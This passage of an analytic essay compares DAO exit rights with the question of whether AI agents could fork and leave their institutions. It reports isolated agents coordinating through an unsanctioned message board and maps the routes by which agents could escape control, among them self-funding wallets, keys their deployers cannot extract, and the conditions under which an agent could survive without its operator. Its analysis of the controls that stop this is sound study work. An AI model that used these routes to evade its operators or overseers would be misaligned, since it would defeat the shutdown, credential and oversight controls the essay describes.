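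There appear to be no public reports of stakers reaching either threshold by October 2026. LDO holders may have avoided proposals that would upset stakers, or they may never have wanted to make any.

### Who can leave, with what and when

| | Moloch DAO | Nouns DAO's fork, 2023 | Lido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can leave | Any member alone, unless a yes vote locks her in | Any holder, once 20% (later 10%) of Nouns are in escrow | Any staker |
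| With what | A proportional share of the treasury | A proportional share of the treasury, through a new DAO | The ether behind her own tokens |
| When | Any time, including 7 days after each vote | During a fork, then at any time from the new DAO | Any time, subject to the queue |
| Effect on the disputed decision | It goes ahead after the grace period | It waits until the joining period ends | It waits, if enough stakers object |

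Moloch's exit right is the strongest for a lone dissenter. A Nouns holder who objected to a payment needed a fifth of the membership to join her, either because they also objected or because they wanted the money. A lone Lido staker can leave but cannot delay anything unless her stake is very large.

The three also differ in what a newcomer could gain by joining in order to leave. Lido stakers take out their own deposits, so a newcomer has no common fund to draw on. Moloch's members decide whom to admit and at what price. Nouns admitted anyone who won an auction and gave them an equal claim on everything earlier members had paid in.

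### Whether an exit right makes a rigid rule bearable

If the club's charter had included ragequit, the 70 members who wanted to spend more could have left with $700,000 and started a club without clause 7. The other 30 would have kept the clause and $300,000. An unamendable rule is much easier to defend when members can leave with their share, because it then binds only the money of people willing to live under it.

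Leaving would still have been expensive. The 70 could not have taken seven-tenths of the clubhouse, and a $200,000 building project would have cost each of them $2,857, compared with $2,000 each for 100 members. Ragequit also pays nothing for reputation or the advantages of a large network. The exit right is therefore worth most when the institution is worth less than the money it holds, and a member of a thriving institution can lose a lot by leaving even if she gets her full share of the cash.

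In that situation, paying people out may be the best outcome. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) argues that if a DAO's well-meaning leaders will gradually waste its treasury on foolish plans, members would do better to close it and invest the money elsewhere. It gives Rook DAO as an example of a DAO that traded below the value of its treasury during an internal conflict. On this view, the traders who bought cheap Nouns and forced a payout were doing something useful.

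This argument suits an investment fund better than it suits Nouns, whose early buyers had paid for creative projects and did not expect their money back. A trader who redeemed a Noun took some of the money those buyers had given for that purpose. The prospect of a payout also changed how people voted, because every ether the DAO spent reduced what speculators could collect. This gave speculators reason to oppose good projects as well as bad ones. Peaster reports similar behavior in 2026, when large holders, citing book value, withheld their votes for months to deny other members' proposals a quorum.

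The objection that exit rights drain common funds is therefore strong against the Nouns design and weaker against the other two. A DAO can protect itself by vetting newcomers, as Moloch does, or by refunding only what each member paid in. Vetting makes joining harder, and limited refunds protect long-standing members less.

### Whether the exit clause must be unamendable

An exit right offers little protection if a majority can abolish it before passing the measure that would make people leave. Spearbit, a security firm that audited the Nouns fork, warned that a malicious DAO could prevent forking by manipulating the fork threshold. Dissenters could still fork during the vote on the threshold, but only if they recognised the danger and gathered 20% of all Nouns before voting closed.

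Moloch's contract avoids this because it has no function for changing ragequit or the grace period. ConsenSys Diligence (2020) found the same arrangement when it audited a later DAO of this type, whose basic time period could be set only at launch. But mistakes in such contracts are permanent too. An audit of Moloch's contract found a flaw that let a member cheat an applicant out of shares. Instead of making the fix the auditors recommended, the developers added a way for applicants to cancel and said they would launch a new contract and move to it if anyone abused the flaw. Ragequit makes such a move practical because members can take their money with them.

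If the Nouns fork had been unamendable, members could not have replaced it when speculators learned to exploit it. An unamendable exit clause therefore protects the minority from the majority but leaves everyone exposed to the designers' errors.

A less rigid rule would be enough if it gave existing members time to leave under the old exit terms before any change applied to them. Under the Nouns refund plan, a vote can change the terms for future buyers, but nobody can upgrade the contract holding Alice's 8 ether, and a vote cannot change the schedule she bought under. On Lido, a proposal to weaken dual governance would presumably face the same delay as any other, so stakers could block it until they had withdrawn.

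The notice period before an amendment takes effect has to be longer than the time it takes to leave. If leaving takes 30 days and an amendment takes effect after 14, people who start to leave on the day of the vote are still bound by the amendment. Seven days' notice is enough for Moloch, where ragequit is immediate, but would not be enough for Lido with thousands of validators in the exit queue.

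Smart contracts cannot override legal limits on an exit right. The Nouns bylaws rank the smart contracts above the bylaws but below the Wyoming statute. That statute limits payments to members, which led verbs to design a replacement for the fork. The limits would have applied to the new association even if no vote could have changed the fork clause.

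## Whether AI agents could leave and refound their institutions

Members of Nouns DAO could leave with a share of the treasury because its contracts let them. AI agents now also operate under institutions, some with rules the agents cannot change. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps with tools, accounts or money. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and controls its hardware and credentials. There appears to be no documented case of AI agents forking an institution. The evidence on whether they could consists of designs, experiments and a few episodes that partly resemble a fork.

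### What governs agents now

The simplest governing institution is a platform with rules. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People can register their agents and read the site, but only agents are supposed to post. An AI agent runs the site and removes spam, according to Khaleej Times' *We've heard of Facebook; what's Moltbook?* (2026). In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent society's rules as constraints that the hosting platform or system imposes. They argue that no valid society of AI agents exists yet, because each system so far lacks at least one of four properties: individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions.

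Agents can also share a charter. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* describes Crustafarianism, a religion that agents on Moltbook created. It has scriptures, a website and five tenets, including "Memory is Sacred". Nothing enforces the tenets, so an agent can escape them by ignoring them.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates five agents that share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. In each round they can propose laws written as short computer programs, and a majority vote enacts them. An enacted law runs automatically every round and can cap catches, move money between accounts or expel a member. But a checker tests every law first and rejects any that would create or destroy money. The agents cannot vote to change the checker, so for them its rules are unamendable.

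Smart contracts could bind agents in a similar way outside a simulation. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain economy for 50 to 1,000 agents with different owners. The agents would vote on working rules such as budgets and deadlines, and each decision would become a smart contract. Foundational contracts would rank above these, and only humans could alter them. Humans would also set the minimum quorum for votes and how quickly an agent's reputation changes. The paper describes a planned experiment, but Rehm noted in September 2026 that it had reported no completed evaluation.

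Registries of agents are also still at the proposal stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a shared ledger of agents' identities, reputations and past rulings. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes legislatures, courts and bodies that certify what an agent can do.

### Copying the rules

Agents could copy most of these rules almost instantly. The five tenets are a few lines of text. AgentCity's contracts would be on a public blockchain, where an agent could read the code, delete the foundational rule it objected to and publish the rest as new contracts.

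The copied text might not do much, though. The laws in Rehm's fishery change catches and balances through a small set of commands that the simulation provides, and they would not run anywhere else. In AgentCity, the system supplies clerk agents that register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into contracts, while humans judge disputes. Agents who copied the contracts would have to run their own clerks and find humans willing to judge disputes. They could leave out the judges, but that would change the institution far more than dropping one clause.

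Platform rules are harder to copy because agents can see only some of them. An agent can read a published code of conduct, but the software that ranks posts and bans accounts usually runs on the platform's own servers. A fork of such a platform would therefore have the visible content but lack much of the software.

### Copying the records

A group of agents that wanted to keep working together would need its memories, reputations and balances. Someone else may hold all three.

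Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model does not normally remember earlier conversations, so the operator or platform has to store a log and include it in the model's instructions. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how much that log can affect agents' behavior. In the basic experiment, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points among themselves for ten rounds, which gave each agent a log of about 30 events. Chen then asked each agent to divide ten more points between itself and two others. Without the log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. With it, they kept 2.8 or fewer on all but two of the 15 OpenAI models.

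When Chen hid the group labels but left the names, agents still favoured members of their own group. Giving those members new names almost eliminated the favouritism on 14 of the 15 models, because the agents could no longer match them to the log. If a fork reunited a group's members but gave them new identities, without a list linking these to the old ones, they would probably stop favouring each other too.

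Losing reputations would hurt some members much more than others. Suppose a registry scores agents from 0 to 1 and starts newcomers at 0.5. After each task, it moves the score a tenth of the way towards the mark for that task. AgentCity's design uses a moving average of this general kind, though these numbers are only for illustration. An agent that gets perfect marks has this score after n tasks:

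score = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

An agent needs 16 perfect tasks to reach a reputation of 0.9. If a fork starts everyone at 0.5, an agent at 0.9 loses the benefit of that work, while an agent at 0.2 gets a higher score. A fork that discards the old reputations would therefore appeal most to the agents with the worst records.

If the ledger is public, agents can copy the scores and balances, as Hive's founders did. On a private platform, they can copy only the records they can see. In both cases, outsiders still have to decide whether to recognise the copied records.

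### Counting the members

Headcount means much less for agents than for people, because an operator can run many copies of the same agent. aivancity's *Agent-Based AI* reports that only 10,000 people were behind Moltbook's first million agents, an average of 100 each. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that some people appeared to be posing as AI, so some accounts were probably not agents at all. If half of Moltbook's accounts announced that they were leaving, this could reflect the wishes of half a million agents, a few thousand operators or one person running a script.

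Copying agents would break an exit rule like the one Nouns DAO used, if the rule counted agents. Suppose an institution has 100 agents and lets a group fork once it has 20% of the members. An operator with one agent needs to register only 24 copies to reach the threshold, since it would then control 25 of 124 members. Blockchains avoid this problem by counting mining power or coins, which cost money to acquire. AgentCity would link every agent to a responsible human, so an institution built on it could count owners instead. A fork would then need the support of enough humans, regardless of how many agents they owned.

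### One hundred agents, sixty of them alike

Leaving together could also be easier or harder for agents that are copies of one model. In the earlier example, 100 users chose between two sets of rules. If agents replace those users, each agent still scores 10 times the share of agents in its institution, plus 5 if that institution has the rule it favours.

Under the new assumptions, 60 agents run the same model with the same instructions and information, and favour the new rule. The other 40 run various models and favour the old rule. All 100 start under the old rule and cannot discuss leaving.

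| Copies that leave | Score of each copy that leaves | Score if one of them had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 26 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 11 | 4.1 |

If each copy assumes the other 59 will stay whatever it does, it stays, like the lone dissenter in the earlier example. Because the copies reason identically, all 60 stay. If each copy instead expects the others to make the same choice it does, it compares the 11 points it would score if all 60 left with the 10 it scores now, and all 60 leave. Decision theorists disagree about which way of reasoning is right. Sharing a model therefore makes the copies likely to act alike, but that could mean they all stay or all leave.

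If the copies reason in the second way, they leave at any bonus above 4, whereas someone deciding alone needs a bonus above 9.9. They don't have to persuade each other or agree on a date. Shared instructions that name a date would have the same effect, although whoever wrote the instructions would then be making the decision to leave.

The copies do not have to be perfectly alike. A copy that expects at least 25 of the other 59 to leave scores more by leaving too. But if only 40 copies leave, each scores 9 instead of the original 10 and, as in the earlier example, cannot recover the loss by going back alone.

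If all 60 leave, the other 40 fall from 15 points each to 9. They would get only 6.1 by following, so they stay and the split lasts. In total, the 60 gain 60 points and the 40 lose 240. A bloc of copies can therefore make a split easier to start without making it a good idea overall.

The assumption most likely to fail is that all the copies favour the same rule. Copies of one model may work for owners with different goals, and even copies with the same goal may be in different positions. In Rehm's fishery, agents running the model Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposed law 85% of the time when it would expel another agent, but 3% of the time when it would expel the voter. A new charter that gave some copies better jobs or larger balances could divide them in the same way.

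### Choosing between two ready-made institutions

Several experiments have let language-model agents choose the institution they live under. The best-known version with human participants is by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). In each of 30 rounds, 12 people chose between two groups and received 20 tokens each. They could keep their tokens or put some into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally within the group. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. Members of the other group could not reward or punish each other.

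In the next example, all seven players are in the sanctioning group. If everyone contributes 20 tokens, each finishes with 52. If one contributes nothing, she finishes with about 67 before punishment and the others with about 47. If each of the other six then spends two tokens on punishing her, she loses 36 and finishes with about 31, which is less than the 52 she would have had by contributing. But the punishers have each lost two tokens, and each would prefer the others to do the punishing.

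Giberson (2006) quotes the abstract of Gürerk's study, which says that people disliked the sanctioning group at first but eventually all moved there, leaving the other group "fully depopulated". But in the final round, 93% of the 84 participants were in the sanctioning group. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result met all their criteria in five cities but was weaker in Warsaw and in Oxford, where only 64% chose the sanctioning group in the last round.

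*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game for language models. In each simulation, seven agents running the same model each chose between two groups in every one of 15 rounds. They could see anonymised results from both groups and their own last five rounds, but could not talk to each other. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

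| Model | Reasoning model? | Choices of the sanctioning group | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 100% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 98.5% | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 70.5% | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 42.9% | 9.3 |
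| o1-mini | Yes | 28.0% | 5.4 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models cooperated less. The agents' contributions support this conclusion better than their choice of group does. Agents running o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group but contributed only about half their tokens, while GPT-4o-mini agents joined it much less often but contributed more. All the models rewarded more than they punished, the opposite of human players.

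Copies of one model agreed almost completely on the sanctioning group in four of the nine rows. In the other five, they disagreed or changed their choices between rounds, so agents that share a model do not necessarily act as a bloc.

These results are from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Most rows average five simulations, but the rows for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from one. The human figure of 93% is for the last round, while the model figures average all rounds, so they are only roughly comparable. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the human experiment. Chen cites an argument by Barrie and Törnberg that researchers cannot distinguish social behaviour that emerges among such agents from behaviour the models learned in training.

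The experiment's design matters more than the age of its models. Both groups already existed, and an agent could switch every round for free and keep its record and tokens. The experiment measures which rules the models choose when they lose nothing by leaving, which is rarely true of a fork.

### Paying to leave a group

Chen's 2026 experiments make leaving more realistic by giving agents a history with their group. In one version with three teams, an agent could give up 3 of its 10 points to switch teams. When nothing had gone wrong, no agents switched in the tests of 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then gave agents a scripted history in which two members of their own team targeted them for five rounds while the others went along. With this history, between 92% and 100% of agents switched on 14 models.

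Agents' statements about leaving poorly predicted what they did. When another team was the persecutor, no GPT-4.1 agent said it would switch teams, but all of them paid to switch when they could. Most agents that left under these conditions joined the neutral third team.

Few agents left their group for a richer one. Chen made 2,304 offers to let agents change groups for free, when some groups were much richer than others. No agent accepted on eight models, and at most 10% did on six more. Agents usually said they stayed because their own group had treated them well. On some models, agents were more likely to move if a rich group invited them. All GPT-4o-mini agents accepted such an invitation, as did about half of those running GPT-5.1, but at most 3% did on six other models. In a repeat on three Claude models, at most 2% accepted.

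Copies of most models made nearly the same choice when their circumstances were similar. This somewhat supports the example of 60 copies, although copies of GPT-5.1 split about evenly. The agents decided separately, so the results do not show whether copies would reason about each other's choices.

The reluctance to leave may not extend to refounding. An agent that switches groups loses the peers who have treated it well, but it could bring them along in a fork. When agents ran on the stronger models, established members also gave newcomers very little, and a fork whose members all moved together would avoid this problem. But Chen's agents could only join existing groups, so nobody knows whether they would have started a new one.

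Other experiments test voice but not exit. Rehm's agents can rewrite their laws and expel each other, but an unhappy agent cannot found a second fishery. With plenty of fish, groups that could legislate survived without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could not, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple tests. When there were too few fish for five agents, legislating hardly helped. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to games like Gürerk's, so its agents compete for power inside a group. These studies suggest that agents can write and adopt a charter, which refounding an institution requires.

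### The nearest cases outside the laboratory

Crustafarianism shows that agents, perhaps with human help, can produce a charter and gather followers. But it did not copy an earlier religion with one rule removed, and its followers did not have to leave Moltbook to join. The same is true of the more than 12,000 sub-communities on the site by the end of January 2026. An agent could copy one of them and drop a rule it disliked. That would be a small fork, but the copy would still be subject to Moltbook's rules. Similarly, if the club's 70 members formed a new committee, the spending cap would still apply, because it covers every committee.

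Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. This is good evidence that agents can find each other and divide up work without permission. However, the agents were cooperating to pass the tests OpenAI had given them and did not set up a successor institution under altered rules, so this was not a refounding. Much of the activity stopped when the agents' runs ended.

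## What would stop AI agents from leaving

AI agents that copied a charter and agreed to leave would still need machines, accounts, money and outsiders willing to deal with them to keep a successor institution running. People currently control nearly all of these.

People may also decide whether agents leave. An operator who dislikes a platform's rules can move a thousand agents elsewhere, whatever rules the agents favour. A barrier that would stop the agents from leaving on their own initiative may not stop their operator from moving them.

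### Machines and models

An agent is a running program, so whoever controls the computer can switch it off. Many operators rent the computer from a cloud company and pay another company for each use of its language model, and either company can also stop the agent's work. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) separates intelligence autonomy from execution autonomy because modern agents can learn and decide a good deal without help, but an administrator can still shut down the server.

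This barrier fails if nobody notices the departure in time, or if the agents reach machines that someone else controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in September 2026. It confines each agent to an isolated part of the computer and can quarantine an agent that tries to get out. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that models had become much better at simplified self-replication tasks but thought them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a newer Anthropic study, from October 2026, in which an openly available model had some success, again in a simplified setting.

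Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, and anyone can then run the model on their own machines. OpenAI did this with two models in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government agency can run them on an isolated network without any relationship with OpenAI. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that it may be practically impossible to stop people from using a dangerous model if its weights are public and it is small enough. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't cut off an agent that runs on them, though whoever owns the machine can still switch the agent off.

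Open weights don't make an operator fully independent either. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that developers often keep their training data and methods private. A group that left with an open model would retain the model's current capabilities, but might have to wait for the original developer to produce a better one. Ethereum Classic has similarly relied on Ethereum's upgrades.

### Credentials and accounts

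To use an outside service, an agent needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that an agent has no legal standing of its own and acts on authority delegated by a person or an organisation. Whoever delegated the authority can withdraw it. Each further delegation is supposed to narrow the authority, so an agent with permission to spend $1,000 a month could let a helper spend $200 but not $2,000. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that can check a chain of several delegations.

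Many organisations also make it hard to withdraw credentials from a single agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and that only 21.9% give agents their own identities. Suppose ten agents share a key and one of them starts working for a breakaway group. The outside service treats all ten as a single customer, so to cut off that one agent, the operator has to cancel the key and issue a new one to the other nine.

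A signing service gives operators tighter control over agents that use a blockchain. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes one, Turnkey, which keeps the private key in a sealed area of the hardware. The agent can ask for a signature but never sees the key. Before signing, the service checks the request against limits on the amount, the destination and the number of payments. If the approved destinations don't include the successor's address, the agents cannot move the treasury there, even if all of them vote to. But whoever sets the policy can change it, so an operator can allow the transfer by adding the address.

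### Money held by others

A bank will not open an account for an agent acting alone. Before lending to a company, a US bank looks it up in the state registry, identifies its managers and contacts them to confirm their authority, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). The bank must also reasonably believe it knows who each customer is. Departing agents would have to leave behind any money in the bank unless a human customer went with them.

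On a blockchain, whoever can sign with the private key controls the money. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), sealed hardware can now generate a key for an agent that even the person who deployed the agent can't extract. The agent can then receive payments and use its earnings to buy computing power. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Some have survived in the market and others have died out.

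A wallet pays for an agent's computing only while there is money in it. If the agent earns less than it spends,

days left = balance ÷ (daily costs − daily income)

An agent with $600 that spends $30 a day and earns $20 can run for 60 days. If it earns at least $30 a day, it can carry on indefinitely, as long as someone will sell it computing power. With the wallet, the agent doesn't need a bank's approval, but it still depends on its customers and suppliers.

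### Registers of agents

Customers and suppliers could refuse to deal with agents that have left if they could identify them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose two tools that would help. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry certificates about it, such as which tools it may use. They note that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a protocol, KYAPay, that combines a verified identity with payment details, so an agent can sign up for a service and pay in one step.

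Blycha and her co-authors go further in a proposal called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A register would link every agent to a responsible person or company and to a record of what the agent may do. Participating services would check an agent's credential before dealing with it and turn away any agent without one. If an agent created another, the new agent would get its own entry under its creator's, with no wider powers. Once the responsible person withdrew an agent's authority, the agent might still be running, but it would have no valid credential. Nobody has yet built such a register at the scale they propose.

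China has built a national identity system for agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described it shortly before its planned public launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities, and the State Information Center knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to. Neither can link an agent to a person alone, so a legal authority has to compel both to trace one.

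How quickly a cancelled credential stops working depends on how often services check it. If an operator cancels an agent's credential one hour into an eight-hour login, a service that checks only at login would let the agent work for another seven hours, while one that checks every request would stop it at the next. In the Chinese system, services that require accountability check each request, but others may not check at all. He and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's registered principal could be a straw man, a real person who has lent their name to whoever controls the agent. Their paper, written by people who work for organisations involved in the system, describes the design and contains no results from its use.

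Registers would not solve the problem of operators who run many copies of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent cannot be guaranteed to be unique unless its identity is tied to particular hardware, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that no current standard ensures that agents casting votes are distinct. A register is therefore more reliable for identifying the people responsible for agents than for counting the agents.

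A breakaway group could copy a public register but would gain little from doing so. The old registrar could cancel the entries, and a new registrar's signature would be useless until services decided to trust it. Website certificates work the same way. A browser accepts a site's certificate because the chain of signatures behind it ends with an authority the browser already trusts. Anyone can set up a new authority, but they then have to persuade browser makers to accept it.

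*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether these schemes would work at scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is exploring how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this work isn't binding, though government buyers and regulators often follow the institute's frameworks.

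### Customers and suppliers who refuse

A register matters to a departing agent only if the people it wants to trade with insist on registration. Suppose an unregistered agent has $600 saved, spends $30 a day on computing, and would earn $40 a day if every customer traded with it.

| Customers who refuse it | Daily income | Daily gain or loss | How long it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | +$10 | Indefinitely |
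| 25% | $30 | $0 | Indefinitely |
| 50% | $20 | −$10 | 60 days |
| 75% | $10 | −$20 | 30 days |
| All | $0 | −$30 | 20 days |

Blycha and her co-authors expect the reduction in harm to be proportional to the share of agents that are registered. For an agent that has to cover its own costs, the effect instead has a threshold. The agent can survive if a quarter of its customers refuse to deal with it, but it will eventually go bankrupt if more than a quarter do. It needs many customers, but perhaps only one company willing to sell it computing power.

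A service can refuse only the agents it recognises as agents. In a lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon accuses it of disguising a shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The agent logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from the site, but on 4 August a US appeals court lifted the ban. The court found that Perplexity had probably not broken the federal computer-hacking law, because the customers, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's site, using the agent as a tool (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). In September the court left that decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

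The decision makes it harder for a platform to use that law against a customer's agent, but it gives little help to an agent acting alone. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that the court relied on the tool's need for a user's direction. An agent that had left its operator would have no user's permission to rely on. The decision concerned only a temporary ban, so Amazon could still win the case.

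Agents could also trade with each other, and smart contracts make this easier. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a way to trade even though nobody can sue an agent. One agent puts a payment into a smart contract, another does the work and submits proof, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Neither agent has to trust or even identify the other. This works for a calculation that code can check, but a contract can't verify by itself that a legal opinion is sound or that a machine has arrived. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that blockchains do not make agents trustworthy, and recommends controls outside the blockchain as well.

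Agents that traded mostly with each other would still need electricity and computers from the human economy, so they might depend on the few people who sell them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a set of markets for agents, which it calls a sandbox economy, can't be completely sealed off if it is to have any value. People could place controls at the points where it meets the human economy.

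### Who owns the money and who answers

The law currently treats agents as things that people use. Chan and colleagues state that agents are not legal entities. A successor institution made up only of agents therefore could not own its treasury or rent a server in its own name, and would need someone to do so on its behalf.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an AI, Orphan, that has separated from Parent, the company that made it. Orphan cannot form a corporation under existing rules, because legal persons must oversee a corporation's management. Its profits go to Parent whether the law treats Orphan as an asset or as an agent. Parent may also be liable if it was careless in training or supervising Orphan. An AI that left would therefore still legally be working for its old owner, even if the owner could no longer find it.

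The rules on liability have gaps that an operator could exploit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense, as an employee or a broker can be. If courts applied agency law to them anyway, a principal would generally not be liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, and an operator could argue that agents who left had plainly exceeded theirs. Blycha and her co-authors discuss another problem, which they credit to the legal scholar Kolt: if liability depends on how much control a principal has, an operator can reduce its liability by controlling its agents less.

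Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents, but legislators and prosecutors have begun to target the people behind them. A 2024 model law from the United Nations trade law commission attributes the actions of automated systems to the people who use them. A US executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including by using agents. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

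A court may have no operator to hold responsible, because the operator may have died, closed down or never given a real name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself when the owner is out of reach. A limited form of legal personhood could let people sue an ownerless agent in the same way. The comparison is limited because a ship has to come into port, whereas a court could seize an agent's money or stop its program only if it could reach someone with control over the wallet or the machine.

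### Three settings

The barriers apply very differently depending on where the agents run and who keeps their money.

| | Agents on one company's platform | Agents with funds on a public blockchain | Open-weight agents on their operator's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the program | The platform company | The supplier of computing power | The operator |
| Who controls the money | The platform company or a bank | Whoever can sign with the private key | The operator, or the operator's bank |
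| What binds agents leaving alone | Hardware and model access | Finding enough customers, and a supplier that will take their money | The operator's control of the hardware |
| What binds people moving the agents | The loss of records and reputation kept by the platform | Outsiders' recognition of the successor | Outsiders' recognition, and the law |

Agents that vote to leave a company's platform have nowhere to run unless someone provides a machine. Their users can start again with a rival, but possibly without the logs that shaped the agents' behavior.

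Agents that hold their own keys on a public blockchain have the most freedom to act alone, because no bank can block their payments. If a signing service holds the keys, its policy limits the agents before a shortage of customers does. Even agents that don't depend on a signing service can't keep running unless someone sells them computing power.

In the third setting, which is often described as uncontrollable, it is mainly the operator who is beyond control. The operator answers to no model developer or platform, and can delete a rule from the agents' instructions in an afternoon. The agents depend entirely on the operator's hardware. Realistically, a fork in that setting would be carried out by people, with agents among the things they take with them and use.

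### What a binding rule has to rest on

A rule meant to bind agents must depend on something they cannot copy or replace. A written tenet cannot bind them, since an agent can copy the rest of the charter and leave the tenet out. Agents in the simulated fishery cannot escape its checker, because it runs on the experimenter's machine and they have no other fishery. A smart contract can keep agents from taking the treasury, but they can still copy its code and leave. To protect the treasury, the contract must also forbid transferring the money to a successor, which The DAO's newContract function would have allowed.

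Some things that agents can't copy are easy to replace. If they can't take a rented server with them, for example, they or their operator can rent another. The size of the loss therefore matters more than whether there is one. In the earlier example, 60 identical agents scored 10 points each under the old rule and 11 if they all left. Suppose each agent also loses c points by leaving, because it loses access to some accounts or customers. Each now scores 11 − c and gains by leaving only if c is below 1. If the new rule were worth 8 points instead of 5, they would leave unless c was at least 4. A loss large enough to keep agents from leaving over a rule they mildly dislike may therefore be too small when the rule matters a great deal to their goals.

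A rule can also survive even if nothing blocks agents from leaving, provided they are loyal to their group, as most were in Chen's experiments, or value being in a large network. But loyalty from training could disappear when the operator installs a different model, and a network's size gives identical agents less reason to stay if they can leave together.

For agents that would otherwise leave, the conclusion holds only if whoever controls the hardware, keys or recognition is willing to refuse them. A registrar who lists every applicant, for example, wouldn't stop any agent from leaving. The people with this control can therefore waive the rule even if the agents can't amend it.

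### Locking agents and users into bad rules

The same barriers would also keep agents from escaping a bad rule. Suppose a platform forbids agents from recommending rivals' products, and a small business has spent two years training its agent there. If the platform keeps the agent's logs and reputation, the business has to accept the rule or start again. The court in the Perplexity case raised a similar concern when it said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also warns that an identity system for agents must not become a walled garden.

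Much of this harm can be avoided without letting agents leave on their own. A platform could give users a copy of their logs and a signed record of their agents' reputations, which a rival platform could check. Users could then take their agents wherever they liked, and someone would still be responsible for each agent.

The objection is harder to answer on behalf of the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues note that some writers think sufficiently capable agents should eventually have legal rights. If agents came to have interests that count, holding them under a bad rule could wrong them too, and letting their owners move would not necessarily help. That question is unsettled. In the meantime, a platform could at least let agents tell someone with the power to change a rule that they think it is harmful, which would give them a voice when they cannot leave.

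### Power for those who hold the keys

A rule that rests on hardware, keys or registration gives a great deal of power to whoever controls them, who could use it to revoke a critic's agents as well as a criminal's. In the Chinese system, neither agency can identify an agent's owner alone. He and colleagues call this separation institutional, since no mathematical barrier enforces it, and admit that a state able to compel both agencies can identify the owner. A private company that runs a signing service can have similar power, because it can change the service's policy faster than a blockchain community can vote, and the agents have no say in the change.

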